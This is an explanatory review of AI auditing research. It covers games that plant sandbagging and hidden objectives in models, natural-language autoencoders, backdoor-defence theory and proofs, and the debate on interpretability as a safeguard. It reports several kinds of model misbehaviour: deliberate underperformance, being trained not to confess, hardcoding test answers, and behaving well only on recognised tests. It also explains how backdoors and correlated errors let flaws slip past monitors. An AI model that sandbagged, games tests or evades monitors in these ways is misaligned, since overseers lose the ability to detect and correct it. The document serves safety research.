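Taylor and colleagues set the harder problem of finding models that deliberately underperform on tests. The red team trained models to do badly unless the input contained a password, as a stand-in for models with a reason to underperform. In a trial game, the red team made little effort, and the auditors mostly succeeded by reading transcripts and trying different prompts, though they missed one underperforming model.

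In the final game, the red team tried to win. The auditors had 160 person-hours and could also use probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two guilty models and accusing all three innocent ones. In another 80 hours, during which they could train the models, they found the guilty model they had missed. That raised their score to two out of five, the same as if they had accused every model.

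The probes had correctly flagged one of the two underperforming models on many of the tests. But the red team had also given some of the models harmless quirks, such as frequent use of double negatives, and these set off the probes too, so the auditors couldn't tell which flags to trust. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It also improved some of the other models, so it works better as a remedy for underperformance than as a test for it.

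The two games used some of the same methods and differed mainly in how hard the red team tried. A tool that succeeds in one auditing game may therefore fail against a red team that tries harder. The study also had too few models (ten) and teams of auditors (one) to provide detection rates. Its red team trained the flaw in directly, as a dishonest supplier might. A model that had come to underperform for its own reasons might be easier to catch, because it might write out its reasoning about underperforming, or harder, because it might adapt.

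### How natural language autoencoders are trained

NLAs, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, were partly an attempt to do without the training data that had decided Anthropic's game. Both halves of an NLA, the verbalizer that describes an activation and the reconstructor that rebuilds it, start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that supplies the activations. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to reduce its error on the same descriptions. The researchers measure success as

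share of variation recovered = 1 − (error of the NLA) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

where both errors are average squared distances. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the NLA gives 0.3, the NLA recovers 70 percent. The first stage of training, on summaries of text, typically gets to 30 or 40 percent.

To test NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the hidden-objective problem to an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The auditor succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models. With an NLA and the ability to talk to the model, the auditor could do this without any training data. The researchers had not reliably seen that with earlier tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that linked the chocolate to known reward-model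 biases. The NLA's training text did not mention those biases. An SAE trained on similarly general text didn't reliably help, because it had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the underlying idea.

The choice of layer favoured the NLA in this test. The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work on the same model had already found signs of the hidden objective. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The NLA also helped the auditor find the common cause of the odd behaviours, but not many more of the behaviours themselves. When the auditor could search the pretraining text, which contained the made-up documents, the search was enough and the NLA added nothing.

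### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used NLAs before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, to investigate flaws that nobody had planted. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

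In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question, and a separate method that traces influence between SAE features supported this. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only when the model wrote its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

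The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched what drives the model's behaviour. In a small experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions offered a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

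### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

Anthropic's figures for how often Claude suspected a test depend on a counting rule. For each transcript, the researchers took NLA descriptions at 50 random points in the model's response and counted the transcript if any one of them referred to a test. This rule is sensitive to false alarms. If each description had a 0.1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, independently of the others, then

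chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 5%

and at 1 percent per description it would be about 39 percent. A comparison with real use is therefore essential. Among 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, and both turned out to be about designing evaluations.

The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The researchers compared evaluations with real use and made the prompts more realistic. They also computed a direction in the activations from the difference between prompts that said the model was being tested and similar prompts that didn't. Adding this direction raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

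This is good evidence that NLAs detect something related to testing. It doesn't fully distinguish believing that the conversation is a test from recognizing that it resembles one, since each of the three comparisons would change both. The percentages also don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing. Random sampling had missed the relevant passage, but even descriptions taken right next to it showed no awareness.

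### What reconstruction does and doesn't guarantee

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a reconstructor can rebuild an activation from any text that identifies it, even a false description. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "the user is calm" whenever the model represented an angry user, and "the user is angry" whenever it represented a calm one. The reconstructor would learn the swap, and its reconstruction error would be as small as if the descriptions were true.

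Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse. That rules out a code that depends on exact wording, but a code that swapped the meanings of two words would survive translation. The edits are better evidence against a swap, because if "rewarded" and "penalised" had changed places, editing the description would have pushed the model towards even numbers. But the researchers tried such edits in only a few cases.

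Many descriptions contain false statements about the text the model was reading. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several nearby positions are more often true. Deleting a true claim also harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to check a single claim. These patterns hold for claims about the text, which anyone can check, but nobody knows whether they also hold for the claims auditors care about, which concern what the model is thinking.

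Longer training doesn't solve the problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B on several tests over 500 training steps. Every score rose steeply in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs became worse at describing how the model solved maths problems and at revealing when a piece of prose was written. Reconstruction is another imperfect measure, because the descriptions that score best on it may omit what an auditor needs.

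Two remedies have partly worked. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 steps in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but applying it throughout training had made them vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the objective so that the reconstructor predicts the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single one. On three families of models, this kept the gains in usefulness while slowing the growth of invented claims.

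NLAs also take a lot of computation to train and use. Training one for a 27-billion-weight model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe the activation at every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger, even if a simpler tool can detect it.

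### How the planting affects the result

Several benchmarks from 2026 show that a tool's score depends heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. In AuditBench, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as a hidden loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, in a 70-billion-weight Llama model. They used either documents describing the behaviour or conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate discreet answers or with KTO, a method that also penalises confessions. The table shows how the investigator's success rate changed when a white-box tool was added to ordinary chat, averaged over five such tools.

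| Source of the flaw | Training against confession | Change with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | +0.9 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

A researcher who tested only the models trained on documents would have concluded that white-box tools help. The best black-box tool raised the overall success rate from 35.5 to 58 percent, but its gains also came mainly from those models.

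A tool can also lower the score by distracting the investigator. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, so the investigator spent its time on false leads. In other cases, the tool revealed useful evidence but the investigator misjudged it. One model cheated by hardcoding test answers. An SAE showed features in it for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator responded by asking general questions about puzzles.

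In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for another source of error. If a model will explain its behaviour when asked, a white-box tool may seem to work only because it prompts the investigator to ask better questions. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some described a false rule, and some gave no explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

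When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, tools that measure each fact's influence through gradients added 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens (which translates an activation into the words it would make the model predict) gave no reliable benefit. Unlike the gradients, they mostly reflected which facts were in the input rather than which ones decided the answer.

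The way Zhong and colleagues trained the models may account for some of these failures. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the original training had damaged the models' general abilities, and they retrained 80 of them with DPO to follow the same rules. The models whose abilities recovered most also tended to be those where the logit lens improved most. They recommend that researchers check each model organism for lost knowledge, poor conversation and unnatural reasoning or activations, and then blend its weights with the original model's:

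new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights

A smaller *q* restores more of the original model but weakens the flaw, so the researcher looks for a value that keeps both.

More realistic training can also make a flaw harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, with a few exceptions. The quirks were often harder to read when the researchers worked them into the model's original preference training instead of adding them in a separate round, and harder still in models that had learned the quirk by imitating another flawed model.

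These two studies are compatible. A damaged model can make a tool look worse than it is, while a separate round of training on one narrow subject can make it look better. Such training leaves traces even when the model is processing unrelated text. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used these traces in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They applied NLAs to the difference in activations between models trained to keep a secret word and the original models, and recovered the word in most cases. An auditor can do this only with a copy of the model from before the flaw, which doesn't exist if the flaw developed gradually throughout training.

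### Flaws that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behaviour that had arisen naturally. In one example, a Gemma model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error almost disappeared, so the names had misled the model. An AI investigator collected thousands of such cases and ran experiments on each. The researchers then asked a second AI agent to predict which changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour, giving it either the transcript alone or the transcript and one tool.

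Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs all failed to improve the predictions, on both models tested and with agents from three companies. This is more striking because three of the researchers had helped to develop NLAs. The tools' readings usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. NLA descriptions stated that link for only 0.6 percent of the changes that mattered.

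Karvonen and colleagues think that planted flaws are easier to find because they introduce something foreign to the conversation. If a model's activations keep representing a word that appears nowhere in the conversation, an auditor has a strong clue. In the Gemma example, the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt, so a tool that lists what the model represents would list it among everything else. A hidden objective might be more like a planted flaw, since a model would carry it into conversations that never mention it. The study is therefore better evidence about diagnosing everyday mistakes than about finding a hidden objective.

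They also re-examined the published cases in which NLAs explained a model's behaviour, including the switch to Russian. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the claim that the NLA was needed, though an auditor with several plausible guesses still has to decide which to check first. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar result for information that a model can't report when asked. Qwen3-8B was better at judging a writer's native language from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, but the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better by reading the essay.

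## What can be proved about hidden behaviour

An auditing game can show that a tool finds planted flaws, but not that an unfamiliar model has no flaws. A proof covering every input could show that, so researchers have asked when a defender can obtain one.

### Tests and proofs

If a tester runs a model on a million random inputs and sees no failures, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in a million inputs of that kind. This is good evidence about ordinary use but almost no evidence about a backdoor. If a single 40-bit string triggers the backdoor, a million random 40-bit strings have about a one-in-a-million chance of including it.

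A proof works from the model's weights instead of a sample of its answers. For example, a classifier might answer yes when 2*x* − *y* + 1.5 is positive, where *x* and *y* lie between 0 and 1. The lowest value of this expression is 0.5, at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so one calculation proves that the classifier answers yes to all of the infinitely many possible inputs. The certificates for saliency maps work the same way, but only for inputs close to a given one.

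### The defendability game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a formal game between an attacker who inserts backdoors and a defender. The functions in the game come from a known class, and each maps a string of *n* bits to 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an ordinary function *f*.
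2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from *f* at the trigger but may disagree with *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description, can run it on more random inputs, and must decide which case it is.

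A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single defence method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Random guessing wins half the time.

The defender judges one input at a time, as a monitor would while a model is in use. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because Goldwasser and others had shown in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient defender can detect from the model alone. The trigger has to be random because otherwise *f* and f* would be interchangeable, so nobody could tell which was the original.

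Functions that output 1 on exactly one input are a simple example. Suppose there are about a million equally likely inputs, each 20 bits long. The trigger will almost certainly be an input where *f* outputs 0, so f* must output 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The defender can flag any input on which the function outputs 1, and will be wrong about once in a million games.

### Defenders with unlimited time

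If the defender can compute for as long as they like, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. In the example it is 1, because no function in the class answers 1 on two inputs. Christiano and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor,

chance of losing ≈ VC dimension × ε

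until it reaches one half, the level of guessing.

To win, the defender learns from a small sample of the function's own answers, predicts the answer on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. A small enough sample will probably contain none of the inputs whose answers the attacker changed. The defender repeats the test with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the VC dimension is 100 and the attacker can change one answer in a million, the proof puts the defender's chance of losing at about 0.15 percent, but it gives no guarantee if the VC dimension is a million.

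A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights. For a language model with billions of weights, the guarantee would therefore be useful only against backdoors that change a tiny share of answers.

### Efficient defenders

That method also takes exponential time. A practical defender must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Such a defender exists for every class of functions that is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can nearly always closely approximate the function from random examples. The defender uses the same predict-and-vote method with this fast algorithm.

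Christiano and colleagues built a class that is easy to defend but infeasible to learn in an idealised setting where every program can consult a shared random function. They know of no natural class with this property, but they did find one where defence is much faster than learning.

A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, branching on its value, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A random input reaches a particular leaf *k* tests down with probability 1/2^k. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches a leaf 30 or more tests down is at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million.

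Suppose the original tree answers the trigger after *a* questions and the backdoored tree after *b*. The two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger's answers to all those questions. These inputs make up at least 1/2^(a+b) of the total. If the attacker may change only 1/2^60 of the answers, *a* and *b* must add up to at least 60. When *a* is below 30, as it almost always is, *b* must be above 30. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches a leaf at least 30 questions down, and will be wrong about once in a million games.

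This defender looks at how the tree arrived at its answer and never runs it on another input. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, and it is the closest thing in the theory to interpretability. It doesn't extend easily to other classes. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula, built from logical operations, in which every operation receives every pattern of inputs at least one time in eight. A defender therefore can't spot the trigger by looking for unusual inputs to individual operations. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form does expose the backdoor.

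### Where efficient defence fails

Circuits of polynomial size can express any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. For these circuits, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and of an efficient form of indistinguishability obfuscation. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains in *Obfuscation*, this kind of obfuscation converts a program into another that gives the same outputs, so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Other researchers constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 under well-studied assumptions.

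Nobody has proved those assumptions. One-way functions can exist only if P differs from NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Whether P differs from NP was still an open question in December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. In October, OpenAI had refuted a stronger conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, with a faster algorithm for a standard logic problem. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time and gives no new results for many other hard problems. It doesn't refute the assumptions behind the negative result.

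The obfuscation is also far too slow for a real supplier to use. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), Buterin estimates that the mainstream methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, and that a newer method based on less tested assumptions is still infeasible.

### Other attackers and other defences

The attacker in this game can write any function in the class. An attacker who can only slip documents into the training data has less control. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a limit on what such an attacker can install when the rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels on the examples. If training installs the rule, then training is itself an efficient way to learn it, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could recover the rule by running the same training. A rule that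 is too hard to learn therefore can't be installed this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker and the defender improved together as they got more examples. When learning the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The assumption about labelled examples favours the defender, because Kaneko's theorem gives no way to find the first inputs that contain the trigger. The theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or optimise the training inputs.

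A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and others gave methods for doing this for some mathematically simple kinds of function. They showed that no such method can beat learning a clean function from scratch for every distribution of inputs, so a guarantee requires an assumption about the inputs. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studied a related game in which the attacker chooses the inputs. It found that a defence exists when the VC dimension is bounded, and that cryptography can make defence impossible for some tasks.

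### Compact proofs

Another approach is to prove something about a particular trained network. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network's mechanism allows a shorter proof.

Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The networks learned a simple method, which is to give more weight to larger numbers and then copy the number with the most weight. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for every step up, so 40 gets about 480 times the weight of 35.

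This explanation reduces the number of cases to check. Suppose the input is 5, 9, 40, 12. The network mixes information from the four numbers in proportion to their weights, so if it answers 40 for both 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12, it must also answer 40 for the original input. A proof that uses this fact only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out.

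| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with parts bounded separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify the attention and direct paths as well | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on leftover errors | 4 million | 0.0003% |

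Using a little of the explanation cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by less than five percentage points. Cutting the computation further lowers that accuracy much more. The simplifications near the bottom of the table save almost no computation at this size, but they would with a larger range of numbers.

The drop from 70.2 to 34.9 percent shows how a worst-case argument loses information. Suppose two parts of a network contribute 0 and 10 in one situation, and 10 and 0 in another, so their sum is always 10. Taking the minimum of each part separately gives a total of 0, even though the two parts are never 0 at the same time. Gross and colleagues recovered much of the loss by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking minimums.

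They also found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. When a network's attention fitted the simple account more exactly, a proof of the same length tended to establish a higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that other methods produce.

These proofs cover all inputs, but they bound only the average accuracy. A network proved to be at least 95.3 percent accurate could still be wrong on up to about 790,000 inputs, and a single such input is enough for a backdoor.

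### How small errors add up

Gross and colleagues approximated several of a network's weight matrices at once. Each approximation introduced a small error, and together the errors did little harm. But the researchers had no explanation for this, so in their proof they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. This made the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound on accuracy worthless.

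*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for this growth from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

where *K* is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If *K* is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after 10 layers is about 10. After 30 layers it is over 10 million. In a real network many of these errors would cancel out, but a proof can't count on that without a reason. The ceiling on curvature that Dombrowski and colleagues derived was uselessly high for much the same reason.

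Later work has extended the method to more kinds of network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applied it to an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. That MLP approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles. The aim was a bound that takes about as long to compute as reading the weights once, instead of reading them once for every input.

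People had to write all these proofs by hand for each network and task. The 2026 paper proposes generating them from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but describes many layers with one set of features. It tests this on a story-writing model with 33 million weights. The bounds were meaningful for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model, largely because features interact. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 percent of the total input from features to a neuron. A training penalty on interactions raised this to 80 percent but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20 percent.

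### A guarantee for feature readings

In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff, in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), applied formal verification to the tools themselves. They ask whether an SAE matches the model over a whole region of activations, including those an adversary might choose. In their definition, an SAE is δ-equivalent to the model on a region if

largest difference between any entry of *h* and the same entry of SAE(*h*) ≤ δ

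for every activation *h* in the region. They call the SAE faithful if δ is small enough, without fixing a value. The same definition covers transcoders, which imitate an MLP's output instead of reconstructing an activation.

To choose the region, they replace words in a sentence with synonyms, record the activations at one layer, and take the smallest box that contains them. Their main theorem is that the checking algorithm is sound, so any δ it certifies holds everywhere in the box. The algorithm can miss a true bound because each step overestimates the range of possible values. Its running time grows with the size of the dictionary and the square of the model's width, which is manageable for one layer at a time.

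They also certify which features stay on the list of the 20 most active. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest value in the box. As with saliency maps, a stable reading can still be wrong, so this certificate means little without the first one.

For GPT-2, the mismatch between SAE and model grew in later layers. Direct searches for bad cases found the same trend, so overestimation can't fully explain it. Retraining one SAE with the verifier in the loop cut the certified δ by about 90 percent and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay in the top 20. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21 percent of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

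The boxes make the results look worse than they would for real text, because they include activations that perhaps no sentence can produce. In the paper's leading example, about culturing a sample in a laboratory, swapping "someone" for "somebody" helps set the size of the box. A search inside the box finds a point where all four biology features drop out of the top eight, but the paper doesn't give a sentence that produces this point. Li and colleagues' test with synonyms is better evidence of what ordinary rewording does.

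The guarantee also assumes that the activations are in the box, which the researchers built separately at each layer from sampled paraphrases. To certify a whole model, they would have to prove that the network maps every point in one layer's box into the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes were about five times too small for this. Larger boxes weaken the bound quickly. In a test with boxes of preset sizes, increasing the half-width from 0.01 to 0.1 raised the median certified δ for the original SAE from 11 to 320. A typical paraphrase box was wider still, with a half-width of 0.69.

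### What this means for large language models

The impossibility result means that every efficient detection method fails on some circuit, but it leaves open whether the circuits produced by training are hard to read. Similarly, the product of two large, well-chosen primes is thought to be very hard to factor, yet half of all whole numbers are divisible by 2. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though they think a trained model could well be obfuscated in a looser sense.

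Christiano and colleagues' positive results don't transfer easily either. They study backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates in training and stops when it detects signs that training is over. That model's triggers aren't drawn at random, because they depend on its architecture and training data. The predict-and-vote method also relies on learning, the same process that produced the deceptive model. They have more hope for mechanistic defences. The computation by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training should be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs, so a defender might be able to detect it. They have few examples of such defences so far.

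A developer also has the training data and a record of the training run, which the defender in the game does not have. In the construction behind the negative result, a defender who knew the secret used to build the function could easily find the trigger. It is an open question whether training records would help as much with a real model.

Compact proofs face a different obstacle, because they can only bound what a person can write down as a score. This is easy when the model's task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formula for deception. The proofs also have to become much less wasteful before they can cover a large model. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of how errors typically combine. This would probably give useful numbers for much larger networks, but it assumes that errors mostly cancel, and an adversary would look for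 inputs or weights where they don't.

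## How much weight interpretability can bear as a safeguard

Nobody can yet prove that a large model has no hidden aims, so developers must decide how far to rely on tools that sometimes fail. In 2025, two people who had done much to promote interpretability disagreed on this. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, expected it to become a dependable check on advanced AI. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the internal mechanisms of networks, had once agreed but no longer expected any method to be that dependable.

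### Amodei's case

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei says that developers grow models more than they build them, so they can't predict what a model will do from its design. Behavioural tests don't solve this if the concern is deception. He compares them to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is plainly unreliable. He also hoped that better tools would settle whether training makes models seek power, which people disputed partly because nobody had caught a model thinking that way in real use.

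Amodei wanted a scan for AI, like a medical scan, that would probably find a tendency to lie, a drive for power or a weakness that users could exploit. Developers would scan a model, correct any problem with more training and scan again. Repeating this until the scan looked clean would amount to training on the scan. He bet strongly that the tools would reach this standard within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. At the time, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic had found 3 percent or less of those in Sonnet.

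He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, perhaps well before the scan was ready. He therefore supported export controls on chips, which he believed could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years and let them use part of that time for interpretability. He opposed any legal duty to scan models because nobody yet knew what such a law should require.

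### Nanda's reply

Nanda replied that this argument relies on a lower standard for interpretability than for testing. He agreed that a deceptive model can fake good behaviour, but said the argument leaves out equally serious problems with reading activations. He doubted that either kind of method would be highly reliable against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, without a breakthrough that he couldn't foresee. By highly reliable he meant something like a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe.

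One reason is that SAEs find only some of the concepts in a layer, and researchers can misinterpret the features they do find.

The tools also introduce their own errors. Researchers have no ground truth for judging how much the errors in an SAE's reconstruction matter. Nanda suspects that models combine some clean structure with a long tail of crude rules and special cases. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he isn't sure.

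Even with an accurate tool, researchers have trouble showing that a model has no mechanism for deception. Finding one would tell them something important, but if they don't find one, they may have missed it. Nanda asks whether understanding 99 percent of a model, or even 99.99 percent, would be enough to rule deception out. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't.

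A capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that particular tools can't read it. Nanda thinks this may be harder than faking an answer. But experiments that used detectors during training have shown that ordinary rewards can have a similar effect even if the model doesn't intend to evade detection.

Nanda still wanted the research to continue. He thought imperfect tools could help with the first dangerous systems even if they later failed against superintelligence, and he wasn't sure how far thousands of AI researchers might advance the field. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarized his hope that detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would help if other techniques caught the rest. At those rates, the tool would miss any given concept about 19 percent of the time.

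### Answers to Nanda

The most ambitious answer came from a commenter who argued that understanding 99.9 percent of a model would be enough, because researchers could build a new model from the part they understood and run that instead. Any deception hidden in the other 0.1 percent would be left behind, so nobody would have to prove that part harmless.

Nanda accepted that this might work with a strict enough definition of understanding. Under today's looser definition, an SAE feature can carry extra information in the exact strength of its activation, or mean something slightly different from its label. Suppose a model has 1,000 components and researchers think they understand 999. If they have mislabelled one of those, the new model will still do whatever that component does. Components that make sense separately might also do something unexpected together. Nanda's main objection was that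 nobody is close to 99.9 percent. Another participant knew of no explanation that covered more than about 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is more optimistic about missed features, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. If large language models are similar, researchers could study their neurons directly and avoid the errors that an SAE adds. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to would still leave much to learn about what they all do together.

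Others argued instead that tests can't distinguish a deceptive model from a safe one if both give the same answers. That is a good reason not to rely on testing alone, but it doesn't show that interpretability is reliable.

Companies also train commercial models heavily to sound friendly and helpful. Models built for auditing games have usually had less of this training, so questioning them may work better than questioning a real product. This might partly explain why black-box tools did so well in AuditBench, although its models were trained not to confess.

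A more modest proposal was to track only whether deception is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next. A tool that catches half of cases can show a trend if it continues to catch half. But if deception doubles from 10 to 20 cases per thousand while the detection rate falls from 50 to 25 percent, the tool detects five cases per thousand both times.

### When two safeguards miss the same cases

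Nanda recommends several layers of imperfect safeguards, with interpretability as one of them. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 percent of bad cases and an activation monitor misses 30 percent. Then

share missed by both = share the tests miss × share of those that the monitor also misses

If the errors are independent, the monitor misses 30 percent of whatever the tests miss, so 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent, get past both. If the monitor misses everything that the tests miss, 20 percent get past both, the same as with the tests alone.

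Behavioural tests and five such monitors would together miss only about 0.05 percent of cases if all their errors were unrelated. But if the five monitors all missed the same cases, they would do no better than one.

Two safeguards can miss the same problem when their errors have a common cause. For example, a model that detects a test may behave well during it. Testers then see nothing wrong, and a monitor that looks for harmful plans may have none to find. Developers can plant flaws in models to help measure this overlap, but only for kinds of misbehaviour that someone has thought of.

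### Making a model less aware of a test

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that represented being tested and subtracted it while the model worked:

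new activation = old activation − strength × direction

The measured rate of misalignment then rose from 0 to roughly 8 percent. The team had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better, despite years of work on them.

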